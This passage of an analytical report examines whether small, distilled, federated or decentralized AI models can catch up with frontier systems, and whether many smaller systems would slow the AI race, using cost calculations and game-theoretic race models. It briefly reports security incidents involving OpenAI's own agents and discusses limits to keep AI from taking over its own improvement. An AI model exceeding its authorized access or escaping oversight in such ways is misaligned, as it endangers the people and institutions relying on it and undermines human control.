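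The reasoning behind the guesses is sound. An agent sends its model the same few kinds of request repeatedly, often in a fixed format, so it uses little of a large model's breadth. The developer can log the requests and answers, group them by task and train a small model on each group. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. Experiments by Żywot and colleagues also give the idea some support, since sub-agents with 1.7 billion parameters did almost as well as sub-agents with 32 billion when the orchestrator was good.

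The most common objection to small models is that larger ones understand language better and so do better even at narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling studies leave out fine-tuning, and that agents break their work into pieces too simple for deep understanding to matter much. But they think "the jury is still out" on an economic objection. A general model serves many customers at once, which keeps its chips in use, while a specialist may sit idle between requests. Someone also has to set up the servers and pay the people who run them.

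A later measurement suggests that idle time can cancel most of the saving. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports tests of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia B300, a recent data-centre GPU. With one user, the chip produced 445 tokens per second and used 994 millijoules per token. With sixteen users, it produced 2,346 tokens per second and used 347 millijoules per token. If the chip's rent is the main cost, a specialist model with one user costs about five times as much per token as a busy one. A tenfold cost advantage over a busy large model would then shrink to about twofold. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a rival chip, so they have a reason to show GPUs at their worst, but a shared chip is bound to be cheaper per user.

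### How often can the cheap model fail?

Suppose that a small model tries each call first and that the large model redoes whatever fails. Let a call to the large model cost 1, a call to the small one *c*, and a check of the answer *k*. If the small model fails on a share *f* of its calls, the average cost is

*c* + *k* + *f*

and the saving vanishes when *f* = 1 − *c* − *k*.

If the small model and the check each cost a tenth of a large-model call, the small model can fail 80% of the time before the saving is gone. At a failure rate of 20%, each call costs 0.4 instead of 1. If only 60% of an agent's calls suit the small model, as in the estimate for MetaGPT, the average over all calls is

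0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64,

a saving of 36%.

This assumes the check detects every failure. Suppose it misses half of them, and each missed failure ruins a task that the large model needs 20 calls to redo. The average failure then takes (1 + 20) / 2 = 10.5 calls to fix, and there is no saving once the failure rate reaches 0.8 / 10.5, or 7.6%. The table gives other cases, assuming the large model is always right.

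| Small-model call, relative to a large one | Check | Failures noticed | Failure rate at which the saving vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | Free | All | 97% |
| 1/10 | Free | All | 90% |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | All | 80% |
| 1/2 | 1/10 | All | 40% |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | Half | 7.6% |
| 1/2 | 1/10 | Half | 3.8% |

Noticing failures matters more here than the small model's price. Small models are therefore a good bargain where software can check the result, for example by running tests on code, but riskier for a contract summary that nobody will read closely.

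Fixed costs also mean that a small specialist model saves money only above a certain volume of calls. If a large-model call costs one cent and the small model saves 60% of that, a company that spends $6,000 a month maintaining the small model needs a million calls a month to break even.

A single company can make each of these savings. OpenAI, for example, sells its own small models. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, scores 148.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, close to the 150.0 of the full GPT-5 from seven months earlier. A frontier company can offer the cheap model, the check and the large model as one product, and keep its chips in use by pooling requests from all its customers.

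### Who teaches the small models

Small models often get their abilities through distillation. DeepSeek, for example, used its large reasoning model R1 to train much smaller ones. In Epoch AI's data on models for consumer hardware, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62% on the science test GPQA in January 2025. By May, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer version of R1 scored 61%. Belcak and colleagues' proposed conversion method also needs a large model at the start, because that model's logged answers become the small model's training data.

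The cost of a distilled model depends on whether it includes a share of the teacher model's cost. Suppose a teacher costs $500 million and each of 1,000 students costs another $10,000. Each student costs $10,000 if its developer pays nothing for the teacher, or $510,000 if the students' developers split the teacher's cost equally.

If frontier training stopped tomorrow but today's models stayed available, small models would probably keep improving for a while, because the larger models they learn from can still do things they can't. If small models keep trailing the frontier by about as long as they have recently, they might match today's best models on common tests within about a year. After that, they would have no stronger model to learn from. Better algorithms and chips would still raise what a fixed budget buys, and reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its teacher where a program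 can check the answers. The pace of this later progress is hard to predict, because small models have had larger ones to learn from throughout their recent progress.

Developers who rely on distillation would be worse off if companies also withdrew access to their closed models. They could then learn only from published weights, which companies cannot take back. Distillation gives companies a reason to withdraw access, since a rival that copies an ability within months leaves them little time to earn back its cost. Epoch AI notes that leading companies already hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

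### The meek-models argument

Cheap models might also catch up without a teacher, simply because extra spending buys less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose training budget keeps growing with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. They assume that loss follows a scaling law of the form

L = 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

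where C is effective compute, meaning arithmetic operations adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader gets the same improvements and also spends 3.57 times more each year, for a total of about 14-fold.

Write g<sub>s</sub> for the shared growth of 3.9 and g<sub>i</sub> for the growth in the leader's spending. The gap in loss after t years is

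gap = 1070 × [(g<sub>s</sub><sup>t</sup> C<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.155</sup> − (g<sub>s</sub><sup>t</sup> g<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> C<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.155</sup>]

where C<sub>0</sub> is the 10²⁰ FLOP that $1,000 buys at the start. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually shrink too, however fast the leader's budget grows.

| Years | Leader's spending on one run | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
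| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

Under the formula, the gap peaks after 3.3 years. *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, an article by Murray from MIT's business school, gives roughly five years for the same simulation. With the older scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues, the peak comes after about ten years. The timing is uncertain, but the later decline in the gap follows from the form of the equation.

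The argument depends on everyone getting the same algorithmic progress. If frontier companies keep their best methods secret, developers with small budgets improve more slowly and the gap lasts longer. The argument also treats training as learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which is a serious limit because most recent progress has come from those methods. They are also unsure whether it holds for contests in which a small advantage decides who wins.

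Their data give stronger evidence that good models can be cheap to use than that they can be cheap to train. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best model priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best model at any price. For training budgets, they had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute, and the gap looked constant or growing. They call those data inconclusive.

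### Whether cheap models converge depends on the measure

The same MIT group has since narrowed the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C).

That condition comes from taking logarithms twice. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of b each year and the meek developer's by a factor of a, their logarithms after t years are roughly t × log b and t × log a. Taking logarithms again gives a constant difference of log(log b / log a), which is about 0.66 for the growth rates above. The gap between the two developers therefore stays constant on a measure that rises exactly as fast as log(log C) and grows on one that rises faster.

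Reliability shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that a single mistake ruins a task, and that a cheap model makes a mistake at 1% of steps and a frontier model at 0.1%. Some years later, the cheap model's rate has fallen tenfold to 0.1%, and the frontier model's a hundredfold to 0.001%.

| | 20-step tasks completed, before | After | Steps at which half of tasks succeed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
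| Cheap model | 82% | 98% | 69 | 693 |
| Frontier model | 98% | 99.98% | 693 | 69,000 |

For the same two models, the gap on 20-step tasks shrinks from 16 percentage points to 2, but the frontier model's lead in the length of task it can manage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

Halving the error rate is also expensive. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 90 times as much training compute on the scaling curve of Hoffmann and colleagues. Whether anyone pays for that depends on the task. Chess programs keep improving, but most players have no use for a stronger one because a program on any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. A hospital that wants its records sorted correctly may soon have no use for a stronger model either, but a company that wants AI to run a month-long project will keep paying for the most capable one.

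### How far behind cheap models are now

Estimates of the current lag range from about three months to a year.

| Models compared with the closed frontier | Lag | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models on Epoch AI's index | 4 months | January–May 2026 |
| The same, by a stricter rule | 6 months | January–May 2026 |
| Models that fit on one gaming GPU | 6–12 months | Up to August 2025 |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate leniently counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. The six-month estimate requires a higher score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Six months is therefore probably the fairer estimate. An earlier estimate, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag isn't visibly shrinking.

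Other comparisons give similar results. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 did so, a closed model had reached 60. On a visual test about assembling furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at about seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse, which may explain some of the difference.

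These lags are weak evidence of what small budgets can achieve, because open models are often huge. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, twelve times as much as Covenant-72B. That much computing would cost about $58 million at the price Gundlach and colleagues assume. Newer chips would lower the cost, but it would still be far above $1,000.

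Models that fit on a gaming GPU are a better test of what people can run cheaply. According to Epoch AI, a card costing less than $2,500 can run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, a Qwen model of 31 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months earlier. GPT-5 scored 69 eight days later. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models may tune them more closely to the benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer.

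In a more cautious forecast, the practitioner Ahmad Osman expects a model as good as GLM-5.2 to run on one such card in about 18 months, around late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026).

Those small models weren't all cheap to make. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B. Yet it scores 62% on GPQA, twice GPT-4's 2023 score, whereas Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B. The difference probably comes from OpenAI's data, post-training methods and experience with larger models, which a new joint project can't get by renting more chips.

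Falling prices help users of every kind of model. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another MIT study, finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 today would cost 10 to 20 cents in a year. But the study also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using costlier models, so the newest abilities remain expensive.

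Spending at the frontier is still rising, though more slowly than the meek-models calculation assumes. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. It has therefore grown by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, while the calculation assumes 3.57. The figure covers all their infrastructure, so spending on a single training run can grow faster for a time by taking a larger share. That growth can't continue indefinitely unless revenue keeps up. If revenue falls short, the gap between the leaders' budgets and everyone else's will stop widening, and developers with small budgets will catch up sooner.

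### What idle computers really cost

A joint project could try to save money by using computers that people already own. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, written for Pluralis, Long (2024) says that scattered machines avoid cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating expense, and can use cheap power that would otherwise go to waste. The investor writing in Fair Observer claims that facilities maintenance and cooling make up about half the total cost of a data centre, and that decentralized runs have already proved cheaper, but gives no figures for any run.

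Both writers have a financial interest, and they overstate the saving. Operating expenses don't include the purchase of the chips. In summer, the owner of a home computer may also pay for air conditioning to remove its heat. Long concedes that many small machines may do less computing per watt than large ones.

The Pluralis-8B run allows a rough cost comparison. It took about 100,000 machine-hours, and its efficiency of 63% means that about 25 H100s could have done the same work in the same 40 days, or roughly 24,000 GPU-hours. The other inputs are assumptions: 0.5 kilowatts for a home machine, 1.2 for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling, 20 cents per kilowatt-hour at home, and $2 an hour to rent an H100. Spreading the price of a $2,500 graphics card over three years of constant use adds 9.5 cents an hour to the cost of a home machine.

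| | Home machines | Rented H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 100,000 | 24,000 |
| Electricity used | 50,000 kWh | 29,000 kWh |
| Electricity cost | $10,000 | Included in rent |
| Wear or rent | $9,500 | $48,000 |
| Total | $19,500 | $48,000 |

On these numbers, home machines use 1.7 times as much electricity but cost less than half as much. If the owners ignore wear because they bought the cards for games, the machines cost only a fifth as much. So the vendors may be right about small runs, although the estimate leaves out the rest of each computer, internet traffic and the staff who maintain the network.

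The cost advantage could easily disappear in larger runs. It is gone if training over many nodes is a further 2.5 times less efficient, and Epoch AI's rough estimate implies that training on 10,000 machines would be 2.5 to 6 times less efficient, depending on how they are grouped. At the upper end, renting a data centre would be much cheaper.

### Who would pay for a joint model

Volunteers can support runs like Pluralis-8B, which had more applicants than it could use. A frontier run in October 2026 would take perhaps 30,000 to 65,000 times as much compute. At Pluralis-8B's efficiency, the electricity alone would cost between $300 million and $650 million, which is too much to expect volunteers to donate.

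Companies with a shared need could split the cost. Say ten insurers can build a model together for $10 million, or $1 million each. Any of them could instead adapt a free open-weight model for $100,000. The joint model must therefore bring each insurer at least $900,000 more in value before the next free model overtakes it. This is plausible if the members have data that no open model was trained on. Otherwise, each insurer would be better off waiting for the next free model. A member could also take the finished weights and leave without paying for the next version.

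A network can pay strangers for their computing with crypto-tokens, a digital currency it issues itself. Long points to Bitcoin, whose miners used about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, as proof that such rewards can attract far more computing than volunteers ever have. By the estimate above, a frontier run on home machines would use 2 to 3 terawatt-hours, so a paid network could supply enough energy.

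On the assumptions above, a contributor at home needs to earn about 20 cents an hour in tokens to break even. But in the long run, the tokens' value has to come from people who pay to use the model, because speculators can leave at any time. An 8-billion-parameter model has to compete with free ones of the same size. Long himself describes a market where the best model earns nearly all the revenue, which would leave very little for a network behind the frontier.

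Pluralis wants to solve this by making the model impossible to copy. If nobody has the full weights, users have to go through the network, which can charge them and share the income among contributors. Avraham and colleagues say splitting the model into stages is the first step, and an extension called Unextractable Protocol Models would prevent anyone from extracting usable weights from a node.

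In principle, a network can achieve something like this by changing the stages in ways that cancel out. If one stage multiplies its input by 2 and the next by 3, together they multiply it by 6. The network can change them to 4 and 1.5 without altering the result. A thief who copied the first stage before the change and the second one after it would get 2 × 1.5 = 3 instead of 6. A real model uses large matrices rather than single numbers. Thieves who control a machine in every stage could still copy all the stages at once.

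Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't stop distillation, because anyone who can buy the model's answers can train another model on them, as developers do with closed frontier models. Unextractable weights also conflict with some of the reasons for wanting a joint model. A hospital couldn't run the model on its own premises, and a community that disagreed with the network's decisions couldn't leave with a copy.

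The article in Fair Observer, whose author founded an investment firm with stakes in decentralized AI, proposes token rewards as a way to keep open models in general funded. These models cost enormous sums to build and almost nothing to copy, so their makers subsidise everyone else. The article cites Alibaba, which had released three closed models in a row, as a sign that companies are becoming less willing to do this. Its account of the funding problem is convincing, whatever one thinks of token rewards. If large companies stop giving away weights, most specialist and federated projects will need another source of base models. A government would be most likely to pay for them, since it doesn't have to recover the money from users.

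## Would many smaller systems slow the AI race?

Even if someone pays for smaller models, the leading developers may keep building larger ones. They race because they expect a large reward for being first and because they fear that a rival won't stop if they do. Many smaller systems could slow the race by reducing that reward or that fear, but they could also speed it up by adding competitors.

### Why more competitors can mean more danger

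In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much teams mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

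Take the version in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same *s* and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

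*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. This chance rises with the number of teams because a team suffers from its own recklessness only when it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

The table gives the chance of disaster in all three versions of the model, calculated from the published formulas with *e* = 0.5. Cutting corners helps a team a lot compared with skill when µ is low, but only a little when µ is high.

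| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters most and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

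In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

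These objections don't apply to every form of federated development. A hundred hospitals with specialist models don't add to *n*, the number of competing teams, because none of them is trying to build the first powerful AI. A network that trains a frontier model adds one competitor. Rivals who merge their projects reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues consider such mergers the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

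### When a smaller prize would be enough

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep their models small or scale up. The payoffs below are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B stays small | B scales up |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays small** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A scales up** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays small, A gets 4 by scaling up and 3 by staying small. If B scales up, A gets 2 by scaling up and 1 by staying small. A therefore does better by scaling up whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both scale up and get 2, although both would prefer the outcome where they both stay small and get 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Journalists also apply the term to the leading companies, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

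Now let a lone scaler get only 2.5, perhaps because others copy its abilities before it can earn much from them. If B stays small, A does best to stay small too, so neither has a reason to break ranks. But if B scales up, A still prefers 2 to 1, which means that racing is stable as well. If A thinks B will stay small with probability *p*, staying small is better when

3*p* + (1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* > 2/3.

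A smaller prize therefore makes restraint possible, but each developer must still be fairly confident in the other.

Copying can also help a developer that doesn't scale up. If a developer that scales up alone still gets 4 and the one that copies it gets 2.5 instead of 1, the stable outcome is for one to scale up and the other to copy. This closely resembles AI today, where a few companies spend heavily and many others reproduce their results some months later.

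Whether firms race depends on the danger of the technology as well as the prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the firms get too far ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level can't sustain restraint in equilibrium. When the risk is high, the firms hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, as in the second version of the payoff table.

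Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information generally raises the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and, unlike real companies, can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is therefore probably the better guide.

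### How much the prize matters

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a lab accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the accumulated hazard by at least

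*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's figures for three labs, this is

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%.

If a common rule slows all labs equally, the threshold is only *r*, or 0.25%, because no lab's position in the race changes. Most of the difference comes from labs competing for the prize.

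| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, arriving early matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, arriving early doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
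| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets κ so that three labs use half their computing power for research. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the contest accounts for less of the danger, but ending it still closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Gan also assumes that each added lab has the full computing power of a frontier lab, which a university consortium wouldn't have.

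The rows on arriving early give the best theoretical case for spreading capability widely. Gan extends this to labs that publish every finding immediately. In that case, no lab can get ahead, and each lab's research moves the frontier for all of them, so each takes full account of the danger it adds. The labs slow down to the same pace they would keep under a common rule.

Gan acknowledges that actual open models are far from this ideal. Companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. The labs Gan describes also slow down only because they fear a catastrophe. A company that thinks the danger is small would not have this reason to slow down, however quickly others copied its work.

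### Copying can also shrink the lead

Rapid copying reduces a leader's safety margin as well as its prize. When all teams know each other's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum safety of 1. With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can afford a safety level of 0.8, but with a lead of 0.1 it chooses 0.2. Copying should lower *e*, since losing hurts less if one soon gets the same abilities anyway. If copying halves both Δ and *e*, safety stays the same. The leader becomes more careful only if the prize shrinks faster than the lead.

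*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the prize in a similar way. A winner gets 1 and a loser 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Say racing raises an evenly matched player's chance of winning from 50% to 82% but adds a 15% chance of a disaster that is worth 0 to both. If the other player pauses, racing pays when

0.85 × (1 − 0.18*W*) > 1 − 0.5*W*,

which means that *W* must be above about 0.43. On these numbers, copying would have to remove more than half of the largest possible advantage before a rival's pause became worth matching.

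So far, copying doesn't seem to have reduced the reward for leading enough to slow the race. Open models keep following closed ones within months, yet the largest companies keep increasing their spending. Perhaps a few months' lead is still very valuable. In Gan's calibration, a six-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Companies may also be racing towards something they don't expect others to copy in time, such as AI that automates AI research.

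Developers that depend on a leader's work may at least slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models' outputs and save computing by adopting methods that others have already proven. The analysis suggests that if American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

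The same reasoning applies to small models distilled from large ones. Their developers are unlikely to overtake a frontier company that pauses, so the risk of being overtaken becomes a weaker reason for the company not to pause. A network that can pre-train a competitive model by itself would pose a greater risk.

### Large companies can join their own data centres

Distributed training could extend the race by letting the largest companies get around local shortages of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre would connect the sites. Over about 100 days, the run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok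 4.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, sending one gradient over a link of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second takes

72 × 10¹² × 16 / (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19 seconds.

Including the signal's travel time, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, compared with nearly 5 seconds of computing per step. The company could therefore exchange results at every step, without the workarounds that volunteers need. Its links would be 100 million times as fast as a 60 Mbps home uplink, yet Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

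Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a few very large sites for as long as they can get the power, because many sites mean more permits, more engineering and more things that can fail. But it concludes that power shortages are unlikely to slow AI's growth much, since companies can spread the work across many sites if they need to.

Google's method for links slower than these also lets a company use chips that are temporarily free. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated a daily cycle in which extra chips were available part of the time. At the largest setting, the number of learners rose from four to sixteen whenever chips were free, which cut training time by 38% without making the model worse. Ordinary training with the same extra chips cut it by 20%. With only one extra learner, Google's method cut training time by 10%, while ordinary training took 7%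 longer because adding and removing chips took time.

Organizers of joint projects hope to borrow idle chips, many of which belong to large companies. As methods for using idle chips improve, those companies have more reason to train their own models on them.

### Decentralized networks as a third competitor

The investor Jake Brukhman argues in Fair Observer that decentralized networks will eventually beat both the United States and China. He says a data centre "can be outspent, sanctioned, or seized", but a network of millions of privately owned machines can't. He compares large data centres to IBM's mainframes, which lost out to personal computers.

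Brukhman says the only question is when the networks will catch up, but the growth estimate he relies on looks fragile, and the networks could run short of computers first. The comparison with mainframes doesn't support his claim much either, because personal computers succeeded by doing useful work separately, whereas computers training one model have to work together.

Even if he is right, this wouldn't slow the race. A network that reached the frontier would be another team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it would be hard to persuade to stop. A company's chief executive can sign an agreement, but thousands of contributors paid in crypto-tokens could carry on with whatever version of the software they preferred.

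Brukhman's other argument is more promising for anyone who wants a slower race. He expects experts in fields such as biology and materials science to build their own specialised models without a frontier company's resources. These developers would compete for customers rather than to have the most capable model. If they took enough of the market, frontier companies would have less to gain from the next large model. Frontier companies could respond, however, by selling specialised models too.

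### The pauses and promises of 2026

Employees of the leading companies have tried to slow the race more directly. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They warned of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". More than 1,200 had soon signed, according to Axios, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Fortune (2026) called the text "notably careful and slightly vague", since it asks for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown.

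On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay. The four biggest AI labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI also announced temporary pauses in some of its training in August and September, after security incidents involving its own agents.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in a second essay that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safety first (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). It continued smaller-scale research during the delay. Amodei also set out five principles for federal law, because he thinks not everyone will follow voluntary measures. The principles listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing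 the Frontier Essay* (2026) include audits, independent evaluators inside each company and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

Six weeks is a small step, but it is a real sacrifice that a company chose to make while its rivals were free to continue. In Gan's model, such restraint achieves little unless others join in. If one of three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas a rule for all three would reduce it to 6%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have a more hopeful model, in which a convincing commitment by one firm leads its competitors to slow down too.

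The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers all the leading American developers but doesn't limit how fast they work. Gan describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, with no penalties. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In Gan's model, if every lab devoted 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, the labs would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

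The payoff table shows why a binding law could do more than a smaller prize. If a law reduces the payoff for scaling up by 1.5, a lone scaler gets 2.5 instead of 4, as before, but if both developers scale up, each gets only 0.5. Staying small is then better whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. Fast copying lowers the reward for getting ahead but doesn't address the fear of falling behind, while an enforced law addresses both.

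Building many smaller systems might make such a law easier to accept. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government limits would mainly protect the largest firms and their profits. That objection is weaker if hospitals, universities and small companies can still build useful models below the limit. But the law would be harder to enforce if many separate groups could exceed the limit.

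### Public models and late entrants

Governments can pay for models that stay out of the race, or they can try to catch up. Switzerland's Apertus belongs to the first group. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in open versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger version took roughly

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

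Training Apertus took 13 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B, but probably 160 to 320 times less than a frontier run in October 2026. Apertus gives Switzerland a model that public institutions control, but it follows only part of the plural path because its developers trained it in the usual way, on one supercomputer.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can make private firms more careful. According to UChicago News, Switzerland is "advancing a similar model". But a company has little reason to change its plans because of a project that isn't trying to reach AGI. A model like Switzerland's Apertus is more likely to affect the race by giving users a free alternative to some commercial products.

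The "Airbus for AI" that Taylor and colleagues proposed for middle powers is closer to an attempt to catch up, since they expect it to need high-end computing. It would at least be safer than separate national efforts by its members. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 and no information about capabilities, three teams face a 33% chance of disaster. Adding a consortium as a fourth team would raise the risk to 50%. If seven member countries entered separately instead, making ten teams, the risk would be 80%.

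That calculation assumes that the consortium takes the same risks as everyone else. Its members could write strict safety rules into its founding agreement, and governments don't need to earn back their investment as quickly as companies do. But they would be paying to close a large gap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A simplified game is limited evidence about governments, but it is a reason to settle the safety rules before the consortium starts training.

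## Would many smaller systems be safer and easier to govern?

Many smaller systems could be safer than a few large ones even if they didn't slow the race. Their advocates expect that people can test limited systems more thoroughly, that a failure in one will leave the others working, and that no owner will gain enough power to dominate the rest. But governments can keep track of a few large developers much more easily than many small ones.

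### The case for limited systems

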